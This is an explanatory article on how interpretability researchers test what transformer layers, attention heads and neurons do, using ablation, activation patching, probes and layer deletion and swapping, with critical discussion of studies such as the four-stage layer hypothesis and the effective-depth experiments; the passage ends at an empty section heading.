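# Testing what transformer components do when there is no answer key

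## What it means to test a component's function without an answer key

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Most of it concerns transformers, the network design behind today's large language models, and much of it produces claims about single parts, for example that a particular layer joins word fragments into words or that a particular attention head copies names. Engineers write the training procedure, but the parts acquire their functions during training, and nobody records what those functions are. Researchers therefore have no list of correct functions to check their claims against. Instead, they usually remove or alter the part, run the model, and measure how the output changes.

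### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. At each position it keeps a vector, often several thousand numbers long, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer in turn adds to it.

Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes how much weight to give every available position, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. The MLP sublayer (for multi-layer perceptron) treats each position separately: it expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, its neurons, passes them through a nonlinear function and maps the result back. Barez, Wu and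 colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as follows, leaving out some normalization steps:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream before layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention sublayer adds its output. After the last layer, the readout (a final normalization and an output matrix) turns the stream into a score for every token and the scores into probabilities.

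The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can remove one term from it. Such experiments are easy to run but harder to interpret, because every later layer takes the altered sum as its input and may add something different. "Component" here means whatever the researcher removes, which can be a layer, a head, an MLP, a neuron, a direction in the space of activations (the numbers the model computes on a given input), or a group of these.

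### How a head gets a name

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) supposed that translating a sentence takes two abilities, writing in the right language and keeping the meaning. They gave models prompts with five example translations followed by a new sentence, and spoiled the examples in two ways. In one version, the example translations were correct but in a mixture of other languages, so the prompt no longer showed which language to write. In the other, they replaced the translations with random sentences in the right language, so the prompt still showed which language to write but not that the meaning should be kept. They then took each head's average activation on intact prompts, inserted it into a run on a spoiled prompt, and measured how much this restored the probability of the correct next token.

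Between five and ten heads, under 1% of the total, made a marked difference. Heads that repaired the missing language cue were labeled "language heads", and heads that repaired the missing correspondence were labeled "translation heads". The two lists hardly overlap. Of the heads in the top 5% on either list, about 13% are in the top 5% on both.

Each name is based on an effect measured in one comparison, and a different comparison can give a different result. An earlier study of single-word translation in Llama-2-7B ranked one head above all others, but when Lasnier and colleagues tested the same model with their own procedure, that head's effect was close to zero.

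### Task answers and component functions

Translation benchmarks come with reference translations and arithmetic tests come with the correct sums, so anyone can grade a model's output. There is no such answer key for what a model's components compute. For example, Lasnier and colleagues class head 7 in layer 17 of the model Gemma-3-4B as a language head, but we can't look up whether that label is correct.

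Checking a model's outputs against the correct answers to its task cannot show what its components do. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can behave identically while relying on very different internal mechanisms. The paper also gives the example of a model that translates English into Spanish and so must choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in the training text every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor, and that one neuron, when active, makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron could be detecting either doctors or men, and every translation in the training text would be correct in both cases. Only sentences from outside the training text, about a female doctor or a male nurse, can distinguish the two explanations. The difference matters because the model is biased only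 if the neuron detects doctors.

A sensible-looking attention pattern does not establish what a head does either. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, write that researchers first treated attention weights as explanations, because a head that attends to the relevant words seems to use them. Later experiments produced the same predictions from dramatically different weights. That result led researchers to shift from observing activations towards changing them.

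### The basic procedures

Seven procedures recur in this work. The examples use a 32-layer model and the prompt "The capital of France is".

| Procedure | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Replace a component's output with zeros | Silence one head and see whether the model still continues with "Paris" |
| Mean ablation | Replace the output with its average over many inputs | Give the head its average output over 1,000 unrelated sentences |
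| Resample ablation | Replace the output with its value on another input | Give the head the output it had on "The capital of Italy is" |
| Activation patching | Copy an activation from one run into another and measure the change in output | Run the Italy prompt with the head's output from the France prompt and see how far "Paris" gains on "Rome" |
| Truncation | Run only part of the model's depth and take a prediction from the unfinished state | Stop after layer 20 and see whether "Paris" already leads |
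| Logit lens | Apply the model's own readout to an intermediate layer | List the top five tokens after each of the 32 layers |
| Probe | Train a small classifier to predict a property from activations | Predict from layer 10 whether the prompt names a European country |

Ablation and patching share one calculation. Barez and colleagues define a component's importance as the performance score on the normal run minus the score on a run with its activations replaced. The methods differ in the replacement they use, which affects the result. A component may never output zero in ordinary use, in which case setting it to zero gives later layers an unusual input, and this causes some of the drop in performance. Kadem and Zheng note that using an average lowers that risk. A value from another input is realistic, but it also carries information from that input, so a head patched from the Italy prompt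 may actively favour "Rome".

The logit lens and the probe change nothing in the model, so on their own they give no evidence of cause. An intermediate state may also be in a format that the logit lens's readout does not fit, so some researchers train a substitute readout. A probe that predicts a property accurately shows that the activations contain information about it, but later layers may never use that information.

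For the size of a change in the output, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i \,(\ln p_i - \ln q_i)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the intact and altered models, respectively, give to token $i$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose the intact model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and some other token 0.1, and the altered model gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it is above zero even when a change is too small to alter the top answer.

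### Necessity, sufficiency and selectivity

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour persists when only that component keeps its normal activations and everything else receives replacement values. It is selective if removing it degrades this behaviour but leaves others mostly unchanged.

Barez and colleagues give each idea a numerical score. Necessity is the share of performance lost when the component is removed, so a drop in accuracy from 80% to 20% scores 0.75. Sufficiency is the share that remains when only the component is active. They measure selectivity, which they call specificity, by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. A removal that costs 30 points on the target and 5 on each of two controls scores 30/40, or 0.75. This score depends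 on which controls the researcher chooses. They also advise repeating the necessity and sufficiency tests with the same number of random components, since removing enough components of any kind will break a model.

Some translation heads are necessary only under certain conditions. When Lasnier and colleagues zeroed 1% of the language heads in Gemma-3-12B, the model could no longer keep to the target language when translating out of English, and mixed several languages in one sentence. Removing random heads did not have this effect. But when translating into English, the model kept writing English whichever heads they removed. Their explanation is that English is the model's default and the language heads override it. If that is right, "chooses the output language" is too broad a description of those heads.

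### Two heads that hide each other

Necessity tests can miss a component's contribution when the other components are enough to produce the same answer without it. Suppose a model must choose between a right and a wrong answer, and two heads, A and B, each add 3 points to the right answer's score. With both heads removed, the right answer trails by just under 2 points, so either head alone is enough for it to win.

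| Heads left in place | Points added | Lead of the right answer | Probability of the right answer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | about +4 | 98% | right |
| A or B alone | 3 | about +1 | 73% | right |
| Neither | 0 | about −2 | 12% | wrong |

Removing head A alone changes no answers, and neither does removing head B alone, but removing both makes the model fail every time. A researcher who tests heads one at a time and counts correct answers will give each a necessity score of 0 and conclude that neither matters, even though the model needs at least one of them. Kadem and Zheng point out that ranking components by the effect of removing them assumes that this effect does not depend on which other components are present, and that this assumption often fails in neural networks.

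Removing one head moves the output distribution by about 0.24 nats, compared with 2.0 nats for removing both, so KL divergence detects a loss that accuracy misses. Testing combinations of heads also helps, but it requires many more tests, since a model with 1,000 heads has 1,000 single removals and 499,500 pairs. In the example, neither head's output changes when the other is removed. In a real model, the remaining components may change their outputs and offset part of the damage, an effect known as self-repair.

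### Double dissociation

Removing component A might harm task 1 and spare task 2 only because task 1 is harder and any damage shows there first. Neuropsychologists, who infer what brain areas do from the effects of injuries, have long addressed this problem with the double dissociation, in which removing A harms task 1 but not task 2, and removing B harms task 2 but not task 1. A difference in difficulty cannot produce both results. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it.

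In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they estimated which MLP neurons mattered most and replaced the activations of the top 0.1% with values from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The difference was clearest for language neurons, where accuracy fell by 20.4% on other language tasks and less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results.

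The separation is less sharp elsewhere. Removing physical-reasoning neurons lowered performance in the other domains by 4.1%, more than half the 7.9% drop that removing social-reasoning neurons caused on other social tasks. The experiment is good evidence that different neurons matter for different families of task, but it doesn't show what any of those neurons compute.

Comparing damage across two abilities also requires a common scale. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examines whether removing single heads and sublayers harms a model's comprehension and production of language differently. The researchers used KL divergence to control for the severity of each removal because it favours neither ability. They still withdrew two summary statistics, one because its scale was arbitrary and the other because a term shared by both scores explained it.

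Neuropsychologists dispute how much a double dissociation proves. The classical inference assumes that the brain consists of separable modules, which is roughly what it is meant to show. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites many studies in which double dissociations appear in distributed networks that have no separable modules in any strong sense. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated damage to a brain network and found that every conventional form of inference, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. The absence of a dissociation also proves little. If two functions each had a redundant pair of heads like A and B, removing any one head would harm neither task, however separate the functions were.

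### A chip with a known design

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system for which the answer key exists. The system was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Atari video game console. An earlier team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are wired together, and the resulting simulation runs the original games. Electrical engineers can describe this processor at every level, from single transistors through logic gates and adders to the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

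The lesion experiment took one transistor at a time, forced its input high so that it stayed on, and started each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. If the system never drew the first frame, the lesion counted as a loss of function for that game.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
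| None | 1,565 | 45% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

The 186 transistors look impressive by the standards above, since each is necessary for one game and unnecessary for the other two. Disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, which is a double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call the conclusion that these are transistors for those games "grossly misleading". They can know this for this chip, whose transistors make up simple general-purpose parts, such as adders, that any program may use. If only Donkey Kong's start-up code performs an addition in which one particular carry digit matters, a stuck transistor in that part of the adder will stop Donkey Kong and neither of the other games. It would also stop any other program that needed the same carry, so the transistor seems specific to Donkey Kong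 only because the experimenters tested no such program.

The 1,565 transistors without effect are no easier to classify. The test ended at the first frame, so a transistor that matters only later in a game counts as having no effect. A transistor with a working substitute is counted the same way. The test also damaged transistors only by holding them on, and holding them off could have given different counts.

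Recording activity without intervening was misleading in a similar way. Some transistors' switching rates closely tracked the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, yet Jonas and Kording knew that the five they examined had no direct connection with pixel brightness. A researcher could use a probe to read brightness from such a transistor and still learn nothing about what the transistor does.

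Their remedy was to isolate a function before damaging anything. If the processor had repeated one arithmetic operation at every step, a failure would have pointed to the parts that carry out that operation. The nearest counterpart in a language model is a pair of prompts that differ in one respect, such as the intact and spoiled translation examples. Such a pair narrows down the information involved, but the model may still perform many operations on it, and nobody has a circuit diagram that would let us count them.

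## Deleting and swapping layers: do language models work in four stages?

Researchers can remove layers from a language model one at a time, much as Jonas and Kording damaged a chip one transistor at a time. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this and, in a separate experiment, swapped neighbouring layers. Most of these changes did surprisingly little harm, except near the first and last layers. Based on this pattern and several other measurements, they proposed that language models process text in four stages. Their June 2025 revision covers 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 12 to 48 layers and 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

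### The two interventions

To delete a layer, Lad and colleagues used zero ablation, so the next layer receives the residual stream exactly as the previous layer left it. To swap two layers, they ran the later one first. If $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$ are what two neighbouring layers add to a stream $x$, the results are:

| Condition | Stream after the two layers |
|---|---|
| Normal | $x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x))$ |
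| First of the two deleted | $x + f_2(x)$ |
| Swapped | $x + f_2(x) + f_1(x + f_2(x))$ |

They applied both changes throughout four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They measured the KL divergence between the intact and altered models, and the top-1 agreement, the share of positions where both models rank the same token first. They also recorded entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability across tokens. Entropy is zero when one token gets all the probability and about 15.6 bits when GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are equally likely.

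Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. That range cannot include deleting the first layer, which was catastrophic in every model. The figure measures agreement with the intact model, whether or not that model was right, and at the lower end more than a quarter of top predictions changed. Scores on three benchmarks followed the same pattern, with large drops at the first and last layers and small ones in between. A single layer is also a larger share of some models than of others, since GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48.

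A model without its first layer spreads its probability over many tokens rather than settling on one wrong token. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, the vector that encodes each token. Every later layer was trained on input that the first layer had already transformed, so deleting the first layer gives them all unfamiliar input. Swapping the first two layers is just as damaging, because the second layer then receives the raw embedding. Swapping the last two layers severely disrupted the predictions of some models but left those of the GPT-2 models largely unchanged.

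In the middle of the model, swapping two layers does less harm than deleting one. Both layers still run after a swap, and only their inputs change. If neither layer's output depends much on the other's, the sum of their outputs barely changes. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the model's operations commute, meaning they give the same result in either order, but say this needs more experiments. When they compared outputs directly in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, a layer moved by one place mostly produced output similar to what it produces in its usual place.

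### The evidence for each stage

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence besides deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detokenization | Join tokens into words and names | Early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| 2. Feature engineering | Work out what the words mean in context | Probes for word meaning do best near the middle |
| 3. Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Logit-lens entropy falls; "prediction neurons" appear |
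| 4. Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | "Suppression neurons" outnumber prediction neurons |

A word such as "shenanigans" takes up several tokens. If early layers reassemble such words, their heads should attend mostly to the tokens just before the current one. Lad and colleagues measured how much attention goes to the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, and found that early layers strongly favour nearby tokens and that this preference weakens with depth. They also found that head 5 in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B seems to join the pieces of a word. They gave the model 16-token sequences, some ending in a four-token word. In those, the head attended most strongly from the last token to the first token of the word. The other sequences did not show this pattern.

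For the second stage, they trained a probe at every layer to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two phrases, for example "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rises through the early layers, peaks around the middle and then declines. The logit lens gives high entropy over the same early and middle layers, so they conclude that the model has built features it isn't yet using to predict. The probe result is weaker than the shape of the curve suggests, because guessing gets 50% and no model's probe gets much above 64%.

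From about the midpoint, the logit-lens entropy falls steadily and the intermediate predictions move closer to the final one. Prediction neurons, which sharply raise the scores of a few tokens and hardly affect the rest, become more common in the same region. Suppression neurons lower the scores of a few tokens in the same way. To find both types, Lad and colleagues multiplied each MLP neuron's output weights by the readout matrix, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's score. In the GPT-2 models, neither type makes up much more than 3% of the neurons in any layer.

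In the last few layers, suppression neurons become dominant and the MLPs' outputs grow larger. To test whether late layers sharpen the prediction, Lad and colleagues took groups of five consecutive layers and ran each layer twice before moving to the next. Doing this in the second half of the model gave the final prediction lower entropy than in the intact model. Repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores, so the extra confidence there was at least partly justified.

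### Which evidence tests the hypothesis

The deletion results suggested the stages, so they can't also confirm them. A similar pattern also appears in ResNets, image-recognition networks whose layers, like a transformer's, add to a running sum. Veit and colleagues found in 2016 that ResNets tolerate deletions, but that the first layer is exceptionally important. Belrose, Furman and colleagues had already repeated the experiment on a transformer in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) and found that only the first layer was crucial. An image network has no word pieces to join, so a critical first layer is poor evidence of detokenization. Veit and colleagues also found that networks without the running sum were not robust to deletions, which suggests that much of the robustness comes from the architecture.

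The attention, probe and neuron results come from separate measurements, and any of them could have contradicted the hypothesis. The attention result is the clearest test, because Lad and colleagues used the proposed first stage to make a prediction and then checked it. But attention becomes less local gradually, so this result gives no reason to draw a boundary at any particular layer.

The two signatures of the third stage are less independent than they look, because the logit lens and the neuron classification both use the model's own readout. An early neuron may promote "Paris" indirectly, by writing a signal that later layers convert into a higher score. The classification counts only direct effects, so it will tend to find prediction neurons late in any model. The logit lens has a similar bias. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, took predictions from layer 15 of the 32-layer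 model Mistral 7B. These matched the full model's top token 5.5% of the time with an untrained readout and 30.2% of the time with a readout trained for that layer. Some of the prediction therefore exists well before the logit lens can show it.

The layer-repetition experiment is the best evidence for sharpening, because it changes the model and the effect depends on depth. But it doesn't separate the fourth stage from the third, since repeating layers lowered entropy throughout the second half of the model.

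None of these measurements tests whether deleting a layer mainly harms the predictions that depend on its stage's proposed function. If early layers join word pieces, deleting one should harm predictions that follow a multi-token word more than those that follow a single-token word. An average over a million tokens of mixed text cannot show such a difference. Lad and colleagues write that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced "framework" with "hypothesis", a word that fits the evidence better.

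### Why a missing layer does so little harm

The agreement score can stay high after a layer is deleted because the layer contributed little, because other layers supply the same information, or because self-repair in later layers offsets the loss. We can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

Lad and colleagues favour an explanation in which many overlapping pathways lead to the same prediction. Their layer-swapping results support this for the first half of the model. When an MLP there is moved one place earlier, its output is closer to that of the MLP it replaced than to its own usual output, so neighbouring MLPs seem to share a function. After the midpoint, an MLP's output is nearly at right angles to its neighbours' outputs, which they interpret as specialization. Yet the models tolerate deletions in both halves. Either robustness doesn't require neighbours to share a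 function, or the later MLPs are more redundant than their outputs suggest. They could be more redundant because vectors at nearly right angles can still support the same answer. If two outputs each have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the direction for "Paris" and otherwise have nothing in common, both promote "Paris" even though their similarity to each other is only 0.04.

A more informative test is to read out the prediction at every layer after the deletion. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) did this in *Is One Layer Enough?* with six tabular models, which are transformers that take a table of labeled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. They trained a separate readout for each layer, skipped one layer, and tracked accuracy through the remaining layers. Accuracy should hardly fall if the skipped layer contributed little, but should fall and then recover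 if it contributed something that later layers can replace.

When Balef and colleagues deleted a middle or late layer, they found a fall and then a recovery, most clearly in the model TabPFN(v2). They generally found no recovery after deleting the first layer. So some of the layers that look dispensable at the output do contribute something in these models. Balef and colleagues call the recovery self-repair, but the curve cannot show whether the later layers responded to the damage or would have added the same information anyway. To find out, researchers would have to compare the later layers' outputs with and without the deletion, or remove layers together as well as singly.

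### Other ways to divide the layers

Later work divided layers using different measurements. Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, estimated how much each layer compresses its input. Salfati damaged attention and MLPs separately. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, compared a model's activations on the same question in different languages. Balef and colleagues adapted the original four stages to tabular data.

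| Work | Proposed stages | Boundaries (layers count from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling, residual sharpening | Approximate; the third stage starts near the middle |
| Fu and colleagues | Feature extraction, compression, specialization | In GPT-2, a sharp change between layers 2 and 3, then a gradual one |
| Salfati | Context building, feature construction, refinement, prediction assembly | In GPT-2, layer 0; layers 2–4; layers 5–9; layer 11 |
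| Shao and colleagues | Conceptualization, reasoning (active, then idle), textualization | In Llama-3-8B, active reasoning runs from layer 2 to layer 19 or 21, depending on the task |
| Balef and colleagues | Latent mapping, feature engineering and labeling, prediction ensembling, prediction calibration | Vary by model; the third stage is clear in only two of six |

Three of these partitions cover the same 12-layer GPT-2 model, but their boundaries don't match. The sharp change that Fu and colleagues found between layers 2 and 3 falls inside Salfati's feature-construction phase. Lad and colleagues place the start of prediction at the midpoint, which falls inside Salfati's refinement phase.

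Fu and colleagues fitted a matrix that maps the activations before a layer to those after it, then counted the directions in which the matrix passes on an appreciable signal, which they call the effective rank. In GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the effective rank is 728 at layer 2 and 323 at layer 3, then rises at every layer to 756 at layer 11. The count depends heavily on the threshold for an appreciable signal. At layer 3 it ranges from 64 to 507 across the thresholds they tried. When they repeated the analysis with a method that can represent nonlinear transformations, the rank stayed high at every depth and the compression largely disappeared. A second analysis, which compared how similarly the layers represent the same inputs, also gave three groups. Neither analysis shows what the layers do, and labels such as "syntax analysis" for layers 3 and 4 come from earlier literature.

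Salfati rounded the weights of one sublayer at a time to 2 bits, which leaves four possible values, and measured the KL divergence from the intact model. At layer 0, the divergence was 4.7 for attention and 1.1 for the MLP. This is evidence against Lad and colleagues' statement that the first layer depends only on the current token, since attention is the sublayer that brings in other tokens. It doesn't refute the statement, because a head can attend to its own position. Damaging attention also damages the MLP's input, since GPT-2's MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it.

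The four phases in this work are less clear-cut than their names suggest. Layers 1 and 10 belong to none of them. Elsewhere in the paper, Salfati groups the layers as 0–2, 3–6, 7–10 and 11. This puts layer 2 in a group where attention matters most, whereas the four-phase version puts it in a group where the MLP matters most. Salfati also measured how well a linear map reproduces what each layer adds in Mistral 7B. The fit improves from 0.17 at layer 0 to 0.45, 0.58 and 0.64 at layers 5, 15 and 25, and reaches 0.93 at layer 31. These values look more like a gradual change than a boundary, though five points are too few to rule one out.

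Shao and colleagues compared activations on logic and mathematics problems in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. In the middle layers, activations are more similar for the same problem in two languages than for different problems in one language. Nearer the output, the reverse is true. This is good evidence that the middle layers represent content more than language, but it does not show that they reason. Shao and colleagues also divided the reasoning stage into active and idle parts, calling layers idle when the similarity between neighbouring layers exceeds 0.94. They chose that threshold after seeing the similarity level off at about 0.95. On some tasks, Qwen2-7B had no idle layers.

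To find the stage that limits performance on a task, they rounded one stage's weights to 4 bits at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. On the logic test ProofWriter, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was between 42.4% and 45.0% whichever of the four stages was rounded, with reported spreads of 1.5 to 2 points. The comparison also doesn't adjust for stage size, although the active reasoning stage has 18 layers on this test and the conceptualization stage has two. Training only the selected stage beat training all layers in seven of eight combinations of model and task, sometimes by a small margin. But this could happen even if the stages are misnamed, for instance because updating fewer parameters reduces overfitting.

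Balef and colleagues found that tabular models, like language models, are sensitive to losing early layers, but they are much more sensitive to swaps and depend less on the last layer. They also trained three small models from scratch: one with six different layers, one with a single layer, and one that ran a single layer up to six times. The model that repeated its layer performed almost identically to the one with six different layers, and the model that ran its layer only once did clearly worse. For these tasks, at this scale, a model evidently doesn't need layers with different weights for different stages. A model that repeats one layer may still go through stages, because the layer receives a different input on each pass, but then nobody could assign a stage to a particular layer.

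All five partitions separate the first layers from the middle ones, and most also separate the last. This is weak evidence for any particular set of functions because the architecture already makes it likely. The first layer has to read embeddings, and the last has to leave the stream in a form the readout can use. Agreement on the number of stages would add little, since that number depends on thresholds and on how finely researchers divide a gradual change. Evidence would be stronger if methods with no measurement in common found an abrupt change at the same layer of the same model. That would show where the computation changes, but researchers would still need selective tests to find out what it does on either side.

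## Skipping layers one at a time and together: do later layers build on earlier ones?

The deletion experiments behind the four-stage hypothesis measured how the model's output changed when a layer was removed. The same change can occur whether the layer's result went straight to the readout or was an intermediate result that later layers needed. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) separated these cases by skipping a layer and measuring how much each later layer's contribution changed. They wanted to know whether deep models use their extra layers to build new results on earlier ones or only spread the same kind of computation over more steps.

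### One layer's effect on the layers after it

They ran a prompt through the model normally and then again without layer $s$. If $w_\ell$ is the vector that a later layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream in the normal run, and $\bar w_\ell$ is what it adds when layer $s$ is missing, the effect of $s$ on $\ell$ is

$$E_{s\to\ell} = \frac{\lVert w_\ell - \bar w_\ell \rVert}{\lVert w_\ell \rVert}$$

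If a layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) when an earlier layer is skipped, the change has length 3. The original vector has length 5, so the effect is 3/5, or 0.6.

For each pair of layers, they took the largest effect over all token positions and prompts, because a late layer may matter only for the rare token that needs a deep computation. A high maximum may come from a single token, while a low one means that no token in the sample showed a strong effect. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They repeated the main tests on two other Llama 3.1 models and three Qwen 3 models.

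In the first version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer at every position. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers wrote, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it. Yet both changed the output probabilities by about the same amount. They conclude that the late layers do important work, mostly independently of each other.

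The second version of the experiment skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effects only after that position. Any effect then has to travel between tokens through attention. For example, if the model computes the price of three apples at one token and needs it several tokens later, skipping the layer that computed it should disturb the later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers near the very top.

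The architecture guarantees part of this decline. The last layer's output at one token cannot reach another token in the same pass, because no attention comes after it. But a layer just past the middle of Llama 3.1 70B still has nearly 40 layers above it, so this limit doesn't explain a sharp drop halfway through the model.

The size of the writes may explain more of why late layers affect one another only weakly. The residual stream grows with depth, and Csordás and colleagues found that the size of each layer's write relative to the stream drops sharply around the middle of the network. Each layer normalizes its input before using it, so a small relative change upstream will usually alter its output only a little. Later layers may therefore still use what earlier ones write, even though the effect is small.

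In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar one in models trained on protein sequences. Qwen 3 32B is a partial exception. Its late layers also have little effect on later tokens, but its early layers seem to work independently too, and the model starts to combine information across tokens only around layer 40.

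### Harder problems and deeper models

If a model solves a problem by computing one result and then using it to compute the next, the second step has to happen in a later layer than the first. Problems with more steps should then rely more on late layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues summarized each layer's effect on later tokens in one number, $e_\ell$, and computed a "depth score", the average layer index weighted by effect:

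$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

If only layers 10 and 30 had any effect, with strengths 3 and 1, the score would be (3 × 10 + 1 × 30)/4 = 15. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of "hops" in a question, meaning facts that the model must chain together. For example, "In which country was the author of *Hamlet* born?" requires two hops. These results come from 20 random examples at each level.

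They also tested individual prompts to see how deep into the model the information at each token remains in use. They replaced the residual stream at one token and one layer with an average over many inputs and measured the change in the answer. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the model and hardly at all after it. If the model had worked out the problem in order across its layers, the numbers for the last step should have stayed in use longest.

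In a different experiment, Csordás and colleagues compared a shallow model with a deep one by training a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. If the deeper model used its extra layers for new computations, its later activations should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model. Instead, the best matches were at the same relative depth, so the middle of one model matched the middle of the other. They infer that the larger model is a stretched version of the smaller one. This is suggestive, but they tested only one pair of models, and even the best-matching layer may predict the larger model's activations poorly. Whatever the linear map fails to predict could include the new computation.

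### What the absence of visible composition shows

These results are good evidence that, in the models tested, harder problems don't shift the average effect towards later layers, but much weaker evidence that the models never build one result on another. A model could carry out two or three dependent steps within its first 40 layers without changing the depth score. A model can also spread a calculation over many tokens by writing out intermediate steps, in which case a harder problem needs a longer answer rather than more layers per token.

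In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) avoid the second problem by testing models on short stories about families. Answering requires combining two to ten relationships, and each story ends with a sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", so the answer is one token. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the logit lens showed correct answers several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Activation patching showed that, in longer stories, information about a relationship generally started moving to other tokens earlier. The researchers call this limited evidence that models adapt their depth to the problem, and suggest that earlier tests missed it because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens.

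In earlier tests, Hu and colleagues compared commonsense questions with grade-school and competition mathematics and found no consistent change in "effective depth". But their measures of effective depth give different results. In Qwen 2.5 14B, it is 58–65% of the layers if it ends where writes begin to strengthen the stream instead of cancelling parts of it, and about 96% if it ends where the logit lens begins to share top tokens with the final output. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, a third measure gave 7% on grade-school mathematics and 89% on competition problems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability, which makes their failure to find an effect of difficulty weak evidence that there is none.

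Transformers can learn to compose results across layers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) describes models that look up the intermediate facts of a multi-hop question layer by layer, and supports this with probes and activation patching. Csordás and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on arithmetic and found, by inspecting a few examples by hand, that later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. When they fine-tuned an existing Llama model on the same arithmetic, the change was marginal.

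We also don't know what composition should look like when we measure it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tracked the layer at which each entity in a multi-hop question becomes readable from the activations. At the last token of two-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer was readable from about layer 10 on average, and the intermediate entity only from about layer 12. A researcher who expects the intermediate entity to appear first would find no composition here, but the model may still have combined the two facts in a less orderly way, or it may have learned a direct association between the question and the answer.

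Another possibility is that composition happens between groups of layers. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that the middle layers of Pythia 410M give almost every token a series of similarly small updates. They argue that most layers work like an ensemble of similar layers whose errors partly cancel. This rules out a strict version of composition in which every layer adds its own level of abstraction, but a few groups of many similar layers could still do different jobs in sequence. Skipping one layer from such a group would do little, even if the next group depended on the group as a whole.

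### Models that grow during training

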